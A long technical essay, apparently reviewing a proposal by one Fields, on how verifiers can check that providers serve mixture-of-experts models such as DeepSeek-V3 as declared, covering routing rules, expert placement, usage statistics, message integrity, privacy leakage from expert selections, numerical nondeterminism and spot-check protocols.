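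A verifier needs the exact rule for ranking groups of experts. DeepSeek-V3 scores a group by adding the scores of its two best experts. Fields describes an aggregate of the scores on each node, and a verifier who took this to mean all 32 scores would favor groups with many middling scores over groups with two very high ones. Sources also differ on whether the biases affect the ranking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* ranks groups by the original scores, while the pseudocode in *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*, which follows the public inference code, adds the biases first.

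Fields interprets this limit as a "hardware-induced routing bias". In his account, DeepSeek-V3 runs on eight nodes with 32 experts each, and each token can be routed to experts on at most four nodes, so the physical layout determines which experts are available. He proposes that providers disclose which experts share a node and, at the strictest of his conformance levels, log the nodes chosen for every token.

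His account fits how DeepSeek trained the model but not how it serves it. The technical report introduces the restriction as a way "to limit communication costs during training", when the experts were spread across eight nodes. For serving, it describes four nodes for reading prompts and 40 for generating answers. The groups stay the same in both. EasyDeL's *deepseek configuration*, which copies the model's settings into a third-party library, lists eight groups and four selected groups as fixed values. The number of devices that share the experts is a separate setting, with a default of one. The router would exclude the same experts even if all 256 were on one machine.

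In serving, engineers instead arrange the hardware to suit the groups where they can. vLLM's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)* describes two placement policies. When the number of nodes divides the number of groups evenly, as four divides eight, the software packs whole groups onto nodes. The document recommends this policy for reading prompts. Otherwise, the software places copies "regardless of expert groups", which the document suggests for generating answers on more machines. NVIDIA likewise says the software tries to keep a group on one node "whenever possible".

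A verifier who followed Fields here would accuse honest providers. In the 40-node unit, each node holds about eight experts per layer, so a token limited to four nodes could use only about 32 experts. The actual router chooses from 128, and the eight it selects may be on eight different nodes. To recompute a route, the verifier needs the group numbers from the model's configuration but not the location table. The node log would be useful only for a model whose router depends on placement. *DeepSeek-V4* removes the limit on target nodes.

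### Experts that move while the model runs

Providers change which experts they duplicate as demand shifts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek's prompt-reading unit adjusts the duplicates periodically, "e.g., every 10 minutes", and rearranges other experts within a node to even out the load. Impala's blog post *Wide‑EP Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) Serving (Part 3/3)*, a weaker source, gives a vLLM configuration that rebalances every 3,000 steps, which would be every two and a half minutes if a step took 50 milliseconds.

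The table stays the same between rebalancings, but the GPU that serves a given token may still change. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a method that solves a small optimization problem to divide tokens among the copies of an expert. Impala explains that this kind of balancing works batch by batch. The copy that handles a token therefore depends on what other users are sending at that moment. DeepSeek was also exploring a design in which each prompt-reading GPU holds, for example, 16 experts per layer and activates only nine of them in any step. The table for such a design would have 512 places for 256 experts, and most of the relevant changes would leave it unchanged.

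Fields requires a new attestation whenever an expert moves, with good reason, since an outdated table sends the verifier to the wrong GPU. The move invalidates the old evidence, and the provider has to generate new evidence before attested service resumes. But if experts moved every ten minutes, each deployment unit would need new evidence 144 times a day, and each time it would have to either pause or serve users without valid evidence.

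Moving experts doesn't change the GPUs, their firmware or the serving software, so most of the old evidence still holds. A lighter procedure would keep full attestation for restarts and replaced hardware, and have the serving software sign a short update for each rebalancing. The update would contain the new version number, the time, the changed rows, the hashes of the newly loaded copies, and the hash of the previous table, so that the verifier could detect a missing version. If only the duplicates changed, each GPU in the prompt-reading unit would have to hash about 2.6 of its 23 gigabytes of 8-bit weights. The verifier would still rely on the software to record every move.

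Moving experts often also limits what anyone can check afterwards. An inspector who traces yesterday's token to expert 17 on GPU 290 may find that the GPU now holds a different expert. The inspector can't then hash the copy that processed the token, so the software has to hash each copy while it is in use.

### Expert usage as a consistency check

Misrouting changes how many tokens each expert processes, so usage counts might reveal it. Fields defines an expert's share as its fraction of the expert assignments in a layer. With N experts, an even share is 1/N. He recommends a warning when an expert's share falls below 1% of the even share (a "dead" expert) or rises above ten times the even share (a "dominant" expert). He also recommends one when the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, drops below 70% of its maximum.

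The tenfold threshold has a flaw that follows from simple arithmetic. Each token uses k different experts. Even an expert that every token uses therefore gets only one assignment in k, which is N/k times the even share:

| Model | Experts (N) | Used per token (k) | Highest possible multiple | Tokens that must use an expert to reach 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 16 | 63% |
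| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 10.7 | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 8 | Impossible |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 4 | Impossible |

Mixtral is one of the four architectures that Fields analyzes, and the warning can never go off for it.

Models that run as declared also differ widely in how unevenly they use their experts. In *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on 16 GPUs and recorded how many tokens each GPU received. They measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all GPUs get the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when a single GPU gets them all. On English Wikipedia text, the coefficient ranged from 0.105 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B to about 0.29 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

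The coefficient depends on the input as much as on the model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-30B-A3B had a coefficient of 0.150 on the Wikipedia text and 0.491 on the same text with its tokens shuffled. On normal text, the coefficient was 0.12 in the first mixture-of-experts layer and 0.63 in one near the middle. A single threshold for all models, layers and kinds of text will therefore miss some real deviations and raise some false alarms. The verifier needs a baseline for each layer of the declared model, measured on text similar to what users send.

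Ma and colleagues also report that the busiest expert received between 14 and 31 times the average number of tokens, depending on the model. Four of the five figures are higher than the N/k ceiling for their model, so the ratio can't be measuring an expert's share in Fields's sense. It would be a mistake to set a threshold from it or to conclude that all five honest models break Fields's tenfold limit. The study also leaves out models balanced the way DeepSeek-V3 is, so it provides no baseline for that model.

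Two of its findings do help a verifier. In the two models tested most closely for this, imbalance between GPUs stayed within about 3% over a 32-fold range of batch sizes, so a baseline need not match the provider's batch size. Data from a single training-style iteration could show an upward trend of 17 to 40% that disappeared after averaging over more iterations and repeated runs, so usage counts should cover many batches.

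Even with a good baseline, usage counts catch only some deviations. All three of Fields's warnings flag load that is too concentrated, so a provider that evens out the load by redirecting tokens from busy experts to idle ones passes. Checking for deviations from the baseline in both directions would catch this if the provider did it often enough. Altering an expert doesn't change which tokens it receives in its own layer, so the counts for that layer stay the same.

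The provider reports these counts itself and could invent them, but the location table makes that harder. The verifier can add up the counts for the experts on each GPU, predict how much traffic that GPU should receive, and compare the prediction with counters on the network switches. The comparison is independent evidence only if someone other than the provider reads the counters.

### Messages between GPUs

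A token's vector can also change on the way to the right GPU, and NVIDIA's communication library adds no cryptographic check to detect this. Fields recommends attaching a CRC-32 checksum to each message where speed matters, or a SHA-256 digest where security matters more.

To use CRC-32, the sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed constant using arithmetic without carries, and sends the 32-bit remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. Any burst of errors up to 32 bits long changes the remainder, and random corruption goes undetected about once in 4.3 billion cases, so the check works well against faulty cables and memory.

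The checksum does not stop someone who controls a switch from altering the message. The calculation involves no secret, so the attacker can change the vector and attach a new checksum. The attacker could also leave the checksum alone. Because the calculation has no carries, flipping a given set of bits always has the same effect on the remainder, whatever the rest of the message contains. For any change to the vector, the attacker can cancel the effect by setting 32 consecutive bits elsewhere. At 8 bits per number, those bits take up only four of the vector's 7,168 numbers.

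SHA-256 prevents this kind of cancellation, but it uses no secret key either, so an attacker can replace both the vector and its digest if they travel together. To detect deliberate changes, the GPUs need a shared key and a message authentication code, a digest that nobody can compute without the key. The code should also cover the layer and the token's position, because an attacker could otherwise swap two genuine messages.

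DeepSeek's way of returning results complicates such a scheme. Its training software sums the outputs of experts on the same node before sending them over the slower network between nodes, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the same transfer method for reading prompts. If serving also sums outputs along the way, the token's original GPU can't check one expert's code against the sum it receives, so each machine on the path has to do its own check. For generating answers, DeepSeek sends vectors directly between GPUs, so a code could cover the whole trip. In either case, a GPU that computes the wrong result can attach a valid code to it.

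### What a public map gives away

Knowing which experts processed a text can be almost as revealing as the text itself. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses four of 32 experts per token in each of its 24 layers. They ran 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, through the model in 32-token pieces and recorded the selected experts at every layer. They trained a second neural network to reconstruct the text from these selections. It exactly recovered 91.2% of 10 million tokens that were not in its training data. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%.

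The expert selections contain more than enough information to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, which allows up to about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits over 24 layers. The real figure is much lower, because some choices are more common than others and different layers' choices carry some of the same information. Nuriyev and Kulp put the upper limit at 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 18 bits.

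Their attacker already has a clean list of experts for each token. The location table matters to someone without such a list who can watch the machines, for example through network traffic or power use. Nuriyev and Kulp note that an observer who sees only which GPUs are active would have to infer the experts from how often each GPU is busy, but can identify them directly when each expert has its own device. DeepSeek's unit for generating answers comes close to this, with one expert per layer on each GPU. With a published table, an observer who sees a vector arrive at GPU 42 during layer 20 knows that the token used expert 18.

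Real traffic is harder to read than the experiment's data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions batches of up to about 256 tokens per expert when generating answers. These tokens come from many users, and an observer would have to separate one person's tokens from the rest. Nuriyev and Kulp tested short passages with complete records from all 24 layers, and did not try the trained network on a different model. One defense they list is changing the experts' identities periodically. Live rebalancing has a similar side effect, but a provider loses this protection if it publishes every new version of the table. *DeepSeek-V4* is more exposed in its first few layers, where a fixed function of the token's ID determines the experts. Anyone who knows the function can list the tokens that match a given set of experts, without training a network.

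A provider can avoid most of this risk by publishing only the root hash of the table and showing the rows to the verifier privately. The routing logs need more protection than the table. Fields's strictest level requires providers to record the experts used for every token at every layer, and he recommends that regulated deployments keep these records for at least 90 days. If the results for gpt-oss-20b carry over to larger models, such a log would be close to a 90-day archive of everything users wrote and received.

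## Why can two honest runs choose different experts?

The same software with the same weights can send the same token to different experts in two runs, because computers round numbers and other users' requests affect the rounding. If a verifier reran a prompt with the declared weights and required every route to match the provider's routing log, many honest providers would fail.

Fields surveys nine designs from 2017 to 2024 and reports that all of them select experts by a fixed rule after training, so deliberate randomness doesn't explain the difference. Some designs add noise to the router's scores during training so that more experts get used.

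### The order of addition

Computers store most numbers in a language model in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a format keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240, so the order of addition can change the total. In a more extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

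A router score in DeepSeek-V3 is a sum of 7,168 products, and the router's input vector comes from many long sums in earlier layers. A GPU splits such sums into parts, computes the parts in parallel and combines the results. Fields attributes the varying results to thread scheduling, meaning that the parts finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is largely wrong for language models, because the operations that produce an answer almost never add numbers in the order they arrive. Its test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits every time.

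The batch, the set of tokens that the GPU processes together, does vary. The software may split each sum into more parts for a small batch than for a large one, to keep the whole GPU busy. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab says a server would always give the same answers if it received exactly the same requests together, but no single user can control or see what the others send.

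*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the batch affects the result. Serving software chooses kernels, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, based on the number of tokens in the batch. It takes the settings for the expert computation from a table with rows for different batch sizes. It also groups the numbers differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and generates the other 50 one by one. This is a problem for verifiers, who would normally rerun a finished answer in one pass because that is much faster than generating it again.

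### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had the model choose the most probable token at every step, which removes all intentional randomness. There were 80 different versions among the 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

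The post behind this result attributes the variation to kernels whose results change with the batch size. It names three operations that need fixing (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) and never mentions routers or experts. Fields cites the result as evidence of "floating-point non-determinism in the routing path", but the post doesn't make that claim. When the researchers replaced the kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. They did not record any routes, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation arose through different expert choices.

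Dense models vary as well. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models under three levels of server load, again choosing the most probable token at every step. The load changed the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 from the dense Llama-3.1-70B. It changed Qwen's final answer to 33 problems and Llama's to 16. Routing may explain some of the difference between the models, but they also differ in size and training.

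### Near-ties at the cutoff

Routing can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one because an expert is either selected or not. *ReMoE* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning routers, states that the selection can't change if every expert's score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. When this gap is very small, rounding errors can exceed that limit.

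Suppose experts 40 and 97 compete for a token's last place with scores of 0.4018 and 0.4023. The router works in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Between 0.25 and 0.5, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, or about 0.002, so both scores round to 206/512, or about 0.4023. Under the tie-breaking rule that Fields recommends, the lower expert number wins and the token goes to expert 40. A router that works in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, would keep the scores distinct and choose expert 97.

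Adding the same numbers in a slightly different order could also break the tie. If expert 40's score came out as 0.4013 instead of 0.4018, it would round down to 205 steps and the router would choose expert 97.

BF16 has only 256 values from 0.25 up to 1, so 256 scores in that range would almost certainly include several ties. Most are harmless, since a tie between a token's second and third experts leaves the selected set unchanged. Fields wants every provider to declare a fixed rule for breaking ties at the cutoff, because the top-k function in the PyTorch library may break them differently depending on how the batch is laid out in memory. He also recommends running the router in FP32. Both measures help, but FP32 routing can't undo differences already in the incoming vector.

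DeepSeek-V3 also has a cutoff between the fourth- and fifth-ranked groups of experts. A near-tie there could have a larger effect, because swapping these groups replaces every expert the token would have used in the excluded group.

Models with many small experts probably have more near-ties. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 experts per layer, keeping total and active size constant. Near-ties made up 2.7%, 6.6%, 11.9% and 23.3% of routing decisions. The measurements come from the first 32 steps of training, when routers have hardly learned to tell tokens apart, so the percentages don't apply to finished models.

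### How often two engines disagree

The most direct measurement on a finished model comes from work on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from its own answers. Developers often generate the answers with one program and train on them with another. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two programs choose the same experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training engine.

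About 10% of the routing decisions differed between the two engines, or about six routers per token on average, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A verifier that required identical routes would therefore have rejected nearly every token, although both engines were running the same model honestly.

The researchers also forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen and left everything else unchanged, which isolates the effect of routing. The KL divergence between the two engines' output probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for a dense model. Most of the extra disagreement in the mixture-of-experts model therefore came from the choice of experts. Tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the engines also became about ten times rarer.

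These figures compare two separately written programs, so they are little help in estimating how often repeated runs on one server would differ. They are more useful to a verifier who reruns the model on different software from the provider's.

### Adding six experts in 720 orders

After the experts finish, the layer adds up their outputs, and the order of addition can also matter. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, isolated this step in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses six routed experts per token. Their outputs can be added in 720 different orders. Using the prompt "why the sheep", Zhu tried all 720 at one token in one layer, keeping the experts, their outputs and the mixing weights the same.

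One setting rounded the running total to BF16 after every addition. Each order of addition left the model in a different internal state, and the model produced 10 different eight-token continuations. A second setting also rounded each expert's output before adding it, and produced 11. In the second setting, a Chinese prompt about a phone call from a friend led to stories in which the friend's company was laying people off under 202 of 360 distinct orderings and hiring under 113 others.

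Some of these differences can't be seen in the text alone. Zhu compared an ordinary run with one that reordered additions in every layer. At one router, the scores of the sixth and seventh experts were only 0.0034 apart, while scores there had shifted by up to 0.0145. One expert replaced another, but the next four tokens were the same in both runs. The fifth differed, changing "not in the fold" to "not in the pen".

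Zhu found the same thing in a larger test, which ran 192 reorderings under the first setting's rounding and compared each with a run in a fixed order. The routes differed in all 192 comparisons, but the eight tokens produced were the same in 69 of them. A verifier therefore can't infer from matching text that the routes also match.

The experiment shows that reordering can change the routes, but not how often it does in practice, because Zhu imposed the orders on one CPU runtime and did not measure which orders real GPU servers use. The result also depended on the rounding rule. The runtime's own rule rounds the experts' outputs to BF16 but keeps the running total in FP32, and under this rule all 192 reorderings gave the same routes and tokens as the ordinary run. A likely reason is that FP32 has enough spare digits to add six BF16 numbers with little or no loss. A provider's declaration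 should therefore state how the software rounds and adds the experts' outputs, as well as the precision of the weights.

The location of the experts may also matter. When DeepSeek's software sums outputs within a node before sending them on, moving an expert to another node changes which outputs the software adds first. To repeat such a sum exactly, a verifier would need the location table in force at the time and a record of which copy of each expert handled the token.

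### Experts with a fixed capacity

In models that cap the number of tokens per expert, the batch would affect routing even if the arithmetic were exact. In the Switch Transformer example, where each expert has room for 40 tokens, an expert will process a user's token if 39 others are routed to it, but may not if 60 are. Losing the expert's contribution can change the result far more than any rounding error.

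A verifier can recompute which expert a token should have gone to, but it can't tell whether that expert had room for it without the rest of the batch or a trustworthy log of dropped tokens. Fields would prohibit dropping tokens during attested service. He points to MegaBlocks, a software method that processes uneven loads without dropping tokens, as a way for older designs to comply. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 avoid the problem because they have no capacity limit.

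In Expert Choice, one of the nine designs that Fields counts as deterministic, each expert picks its tokens from the batch, so a token's route also depends by design on the other tokens in the batch.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Engineers usually achieve this by fixing how the kernel divides each sum. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab uses a single configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, it fixes the size of the parts and lets their number vary. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four parts of 250 one time and two of 500 another.

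Fixing the method slows the model down, since the fixed method is rarely the fastest one for a given batch. Fields estimated, without measuring, that the loss was 30 to 40% of throughput. Several groups have measured it, including Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues. *LLM-42* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) also measure the loss, and both propose ways to make answers repeatable with less slowdown.

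| Source | Test | Cost of batch-invariant operation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 requests | 55 seconds, later 42, against 26 normally |
| *LLM-42* | 11 requests together, one of which needs a repeatable answer | Throughput falls by 56% |
| *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in vLLM | More than twice the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B in SGLang on one GPU | Median latency rises by 39 to 49% |
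| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times the latency in SGLang, 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM |

Fields's estimate agrees with the better of Thinking Machines Lab's two results, an increase from 26 to 42 seconds, which is a 38% loss of throughput. The estimate is too low for several other tests, and the figures for four GPUs are much worse. The highest four-GPU figures come from overloaded servers, where requests piled up and a modest slowdown became a long wait. For offline work on one GPU, however, the results of Xin and colleagues imply that SGLang's mode loses only 14 to 17% of throughput.

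Newer methods add less latency. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels. Their system fixes those choices before serving begins, and its latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engines. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed only nine fixed values. However, the settings have to suit the traffic. In the worst case, requests took 4.17 times as long under settings tuned for another kind of request. *BlockLock* keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the shape of the batch instead, which added 5.4 to 6.9% to latency in tests with batches of four.

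A provider that adopted one of these methods could let a verifier compare results bit for bit, but only on a matching setup. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or version of PyTorch may change the result. Xin and colleagues say their outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model and the same fixed settings. They got repeatable answers on both NVIDIA's H100 and the newer B200, but the answers match only between GPUs of the same type. Dividing the model over a different number of GPUs also changes the sums. *CoRun* (2026), a related system paper, describes kernels that solve this by adding in the order of one fixed tree, regardless of the number of GPUs.

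Even on identical hardware, other requests in a batch can still change a run's results. Certain 8-bit formats scale all the numbers in a batch by a common factor, so one user's unusually large value changes the rounding of everyone else's. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed one of the tests by Xin and colleagues. When it picked tokens at random from a fixed seed, answers changed if another request in the batch used different sampling settings. Their tests on four GPUs split each matrix among the GPUs, whereas a large deployment places whole experts on different machines and moves them during service, so the reported overheads may not hold there.

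### Exact match or tolerance

A verifier checking routes can therefore require exact agreement, but then the provider has to accept slower service and the verifier needs the same type of GPU, software and settings. Integer arithmetic would remove the dependence on the order of addition, but the model would have to run in integers. Alternatively, the verifier can allow some disagreement and use honest runs to set the limit, separately for each model and setup.

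Any tolerance also allows small deliberate changes. Suppose honest runs disagree on 10% of routing decisions, as in the comparison of SGLang and Megatron, and the verifier accepts up to 12% disagreement. A provider could then override 2% of the decisions, or about one layer per token in DeepSeek-V3, and still pass.

The verifier can do better by looking at the scores in each disagreement. Rounding can't explain why an expert with a score of 0.2 replaced one with 0.6, so even one such swap is suspicious, while a swap between 0.4018 and 0.4023 is not. But if a provider overrides the router only at near-ties, always in favor of the less busy expert, each swap looks like the result of rounding. Only a consistent bias toward less busy experts over many tokens would reveal the overrides.

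## How does a spot check work, step by step?

The provider writes the records used in a spot check, so the steps must be ordered to prevent the provider from tailoring those records to the test. Fields does not discuss this order, but two other papers do. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model's computation into blocks and checks a random selection of them. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer.

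Both designs use proofs or trusted hardware so that the verifier never needs the weights. The steps are in the same order in the simpler case where the model is open and the verifier reruns part of it directly.

### Commit, draw, open, recompute

Before service starts, the two sides fix the root hash of the weights, the routing settings, the tolerances and the method of drawing samples. In Lim and Yong's design, the verifier always takes these from its own copy, never from a receipt sent by the provider. Each check then has four steps:

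1. **Commit.** While answering a request, the provider records the prompt, the answer, every token's route at every layer, and the vectors that pass between layers. It builds a Merkle tree over these records, with each record's position included in its leaf, and returns the root hash with the answer.
2. **Draw.** The verifier picks tokens and layers at random and sends the provider the list.
3. **Open.** The provider sends the listed records with their sibling hashes. The verifier checks that they lead to the root and that none is missing or replaced.
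4. **Recompute.** Starting from the recorded inputs, the verifier reruns the sampled part with the declared weights and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

Guo and colleagues also mix a secret random number into the commitment. In a Merkle tree, every record needs its own random number, because the sibling hashes sent in step 3 can include digests of neighboring records. Without the random numbers, someone could guess a neighboring token's route, hash the guess and check whether it matches the digest.

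### What fails in a different order

The verifier announces the sample only after the provider has committed, because a provider that knew the sample beforehand could evade the check. If it had cut the number of experts from eight to four, it could use all eight for the sampled tokens and four for the rest. It could also serve the whole answer with a 4-bit copy, then rerun the sampled tokens with the genuine weights and hand over accurate records of the rerun, which played no part in producing the answer.

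The provider also must not know in advance which prompts will be audited. In the design by Guo and colleagues, the auditor's prompts look like any other user's, and the auditor asks for evidence only after receiving the answer and the commitment. If the auditor asked earlier, the provider could run the declared model for auditors and a cheaper one for customers.

The provider opens records after the draw because, if it could choose which records to show, it would leave out the bad ones. Refusing to open a record must also carry a penalty. Otherwise, a provider could claim that a server had crashed whenever the draw picked a false record. Lim and Yong leave the penalty to whoever runs the service. One workable rule would count a record as failed if it doesn't arrive by a deadline, with a small allowance for real outages.

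Recomputation comes last for a practical reason: the verifier needs the recorded route and inputs before it can start.

### Who chooses the sample

The verifier's message in step 2 prevents the provider from trying different commitments until one gives a favorable sample. If the sample were calculated from the commitment itself, for example by hashing the root, anyone could repeat the calculation, and the provider couldn't pick the sample directly. But if the sample included a false record, the provider could change something and commit again, repeating this until the sample contained none.

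Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, a small early language model, which they divided into 27 blocks. They always checked the first and last blocks and drew the others at random from the remaining 25. Falsifying one vector between two blocks made both blocks wrong. Each new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker only had to redo the commitment to the false vector, not rerun the model. Even if the verifier drew 20 of the 25 blocks, one attempt in 30 would escape detection, so the search would take less than half a second on average.

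The random choice therefore has to come from outside the provider, after the commitment. The verifier can send a fresh random number, or both sides can use a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. If they use a beacon, they have to agree in advance on which number to use. Each request also needs exactly one registered commitment. Otherwise the provider could register many before the beacon's number came out and later present whichever one would pass the check. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside random number but doesn't include the registration service, and their performance tests used neither.

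### Forced-route replay

In step 4, the verifier uses forced-route replay, in which it takes the experts listed in the provider's record and computes everything else itself. If it selected experts with its own copy of the router, a near-tie could send the token to a different expert for harmless reasons, and the outputs would no longer be comparable.

Ma and colleagues developed this technique for training, where they used it to make Megatron use the experts SGLang had selected. Megatron still computes the mixing weights from its own scores. Suppose the record lists experts 3 and 7, and the verifier's scores for them are 0.8 and 0.6. The mixing weights are then 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43, even if expert 9 scored higher than expert 7.

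Serving engines can already record the data a spot check needs. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, describes how SGLang returns the selected experts along with the generated tokens. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes vLLM writing them to a shared memory buffer as it generates each token. In both cases the trainer accepts the recorded route as true, which is reasonable when one developer runs both the serving engine and the trainer.

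If the replayed output matches the recorded one within the tolerance, the declared experts produce that output from that input. An altered expert, a corrupted message or a large enough loss of precision would cause a mismatch. But forced-route replay does not detect a false route. If the provider sends a token to two idle experts and records them truthfully, the verifier runs the same two experts and gets the same output.

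### The margin test

Guo and colleagues recognize this problem. When a verifier forces a recorded decision, it also has to measure how far that decision is from what its own scores support. The simplest measure uses the selection scores, meaning each expert's score plus its bias:

margin = highest selection score among the experts not reported − lowest selection score among the reported experts

If the margin is zero or negative, the reported experts are the verifier's own top k, apart from exact ties. A positive margin means the verifier would have chosen different experts, and rounding is a plausible explanation only if the margin is within the tolerance.

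Take a layer that uses two experts per token, with a tolerance of 0.01. The provider reports experts 3 and 7. All other experts score lower than the three shown here:

| Case | Expert 3 | Expert 7 | Expert 9 | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 | Accept |
| Clear gap | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.150 | Reject |

The verifier would have picked expert 9 in both cases. But BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding can easily reverse a gap of 0.002. A gap of 0.15 is about 38 times that spacing, so rounding is much less likely to reverse it.

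The verifier should set the tolerance using honest runs. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.005, the gap between two experts' scores can change by up to 0.01, so the tolerance may need to be that large. The right value also depends on the scoring function. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function, which has no upper limit, so a tolerance set for DeepSeek-V3 may not suit V4. The verifier needs no tolerance in the early layers where a fixed function of the token's ID picks the experts, because the reported experts must match exactly.

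Guo and colleagues use a related measure, the smallest total change to the scores that would make the reported experts the top k. This equals the margin when only one expert differs, but the changes add up when several do. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the provider reports the lowest two. The margin is 0.5, but the total change is 0.8. Adding up the changes makes it harder for a provider to hide several small overrides in one route. The provider has to store only the expert numbers, because the verifier recomputes the scores.

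For DeepSeek-V3, the verifier also has to compare group scores and allow for near-ties, because the router chooses four groups of experts before choosing the experts. An honest provider may report an expert from a group that narrowly missed the verifier's top four. A group's score is the sum of two experts' scores, so rounding can move it twice as far as a single expert's score.

Neither test is enough by itself:

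| What the provider did | Forced-route replay | Margin test |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the router and reported the route | Match | Pass |
| Overrode the router and reported the actual route | Match | Fail |
| Overrode the router but reported the router's choice | Mismatch | Pass |
| Used four experts but reported the correct eight | Mismatch | Pass |
| Followed the router but ran an altered expert | Mismatch | Pass |

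These results hold if the deviations are larger than the tolerances. A provider that used four experts and reported only four would fail before either test was run, because the record should list eight.

### How much to replay

The verifier can replay a single expert, a block of layers or the whole model. For DeepSeek-V3, with weights stored at 8 bits per parameter, the choices compare as follows:

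| Unit | What the verifier needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 44 megabytes of weights, one input vector and the recorded output | This expert produces this output from this input |
| A block of layers | The block's weights, the incoming vectors of all tokens up to the sampled one, and their routes | The block's output follows from its recorded input |
| The whole model | All 671 gigabytes of weights, the prompt, the answer and every route | The recorded results follow from the prompt |

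Replaying one expert takes little computation but a lot of record-keeping. Because the commitment comes before the draw, the provider has to record everything the verifier might ask for. Each token produces 464 expert outputs, which take up 6.7 megabytes at 16 bits per number. If the provider records only the vectors entering the first layer and leaving each of the 61 layers, the total falls to about 0.9 megabytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a thousand tokens.

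The provider can't save space by keeping only the hashes and recomputing the vectors on request. A rerun in a different batch may round differently, so an honest provider without batch-invariant kernels could fail to open its own commitment. Such a provider has to store the vectors until the audit, so the audit has to follow soon after the answer. Guo and colleagues let the provider delete its records after a set time if nobody requests an audit.

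A block of layers is harder to replay than a single expert because attention draws on earlier tokens. To recompute token 500 at layer 20, the verifier needs information from the previous 499 tokens at that layer, which it can recompute from their incoming vectors. The provider could also commit to the data the model already caches for attention. In DeepSeek-V3, this is a compressed vector and a small positional key for each token. The blocks in Lim and Yong's design cover all tokens at once and are mostly about half a layer long. Llama-2-70B, a dense model with 80 layers, has 163 blocks.

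Replaying the whole model requires the most hardware but the fewest records. The verifier reads the prompt and the answer in one pass and imposes the recorded routes. The provider doesn't have to store vectors as starting points, though it should still commit to a small sample of internal values for comparison. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes one such method, TOPLOC, which records the 128 largest values from the final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token. But rounding differences can build up through all 61 layers, so the tolerances probably have to be wider than for a block that starts from a recorded vector.

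### Linking a sample to the user's prompt

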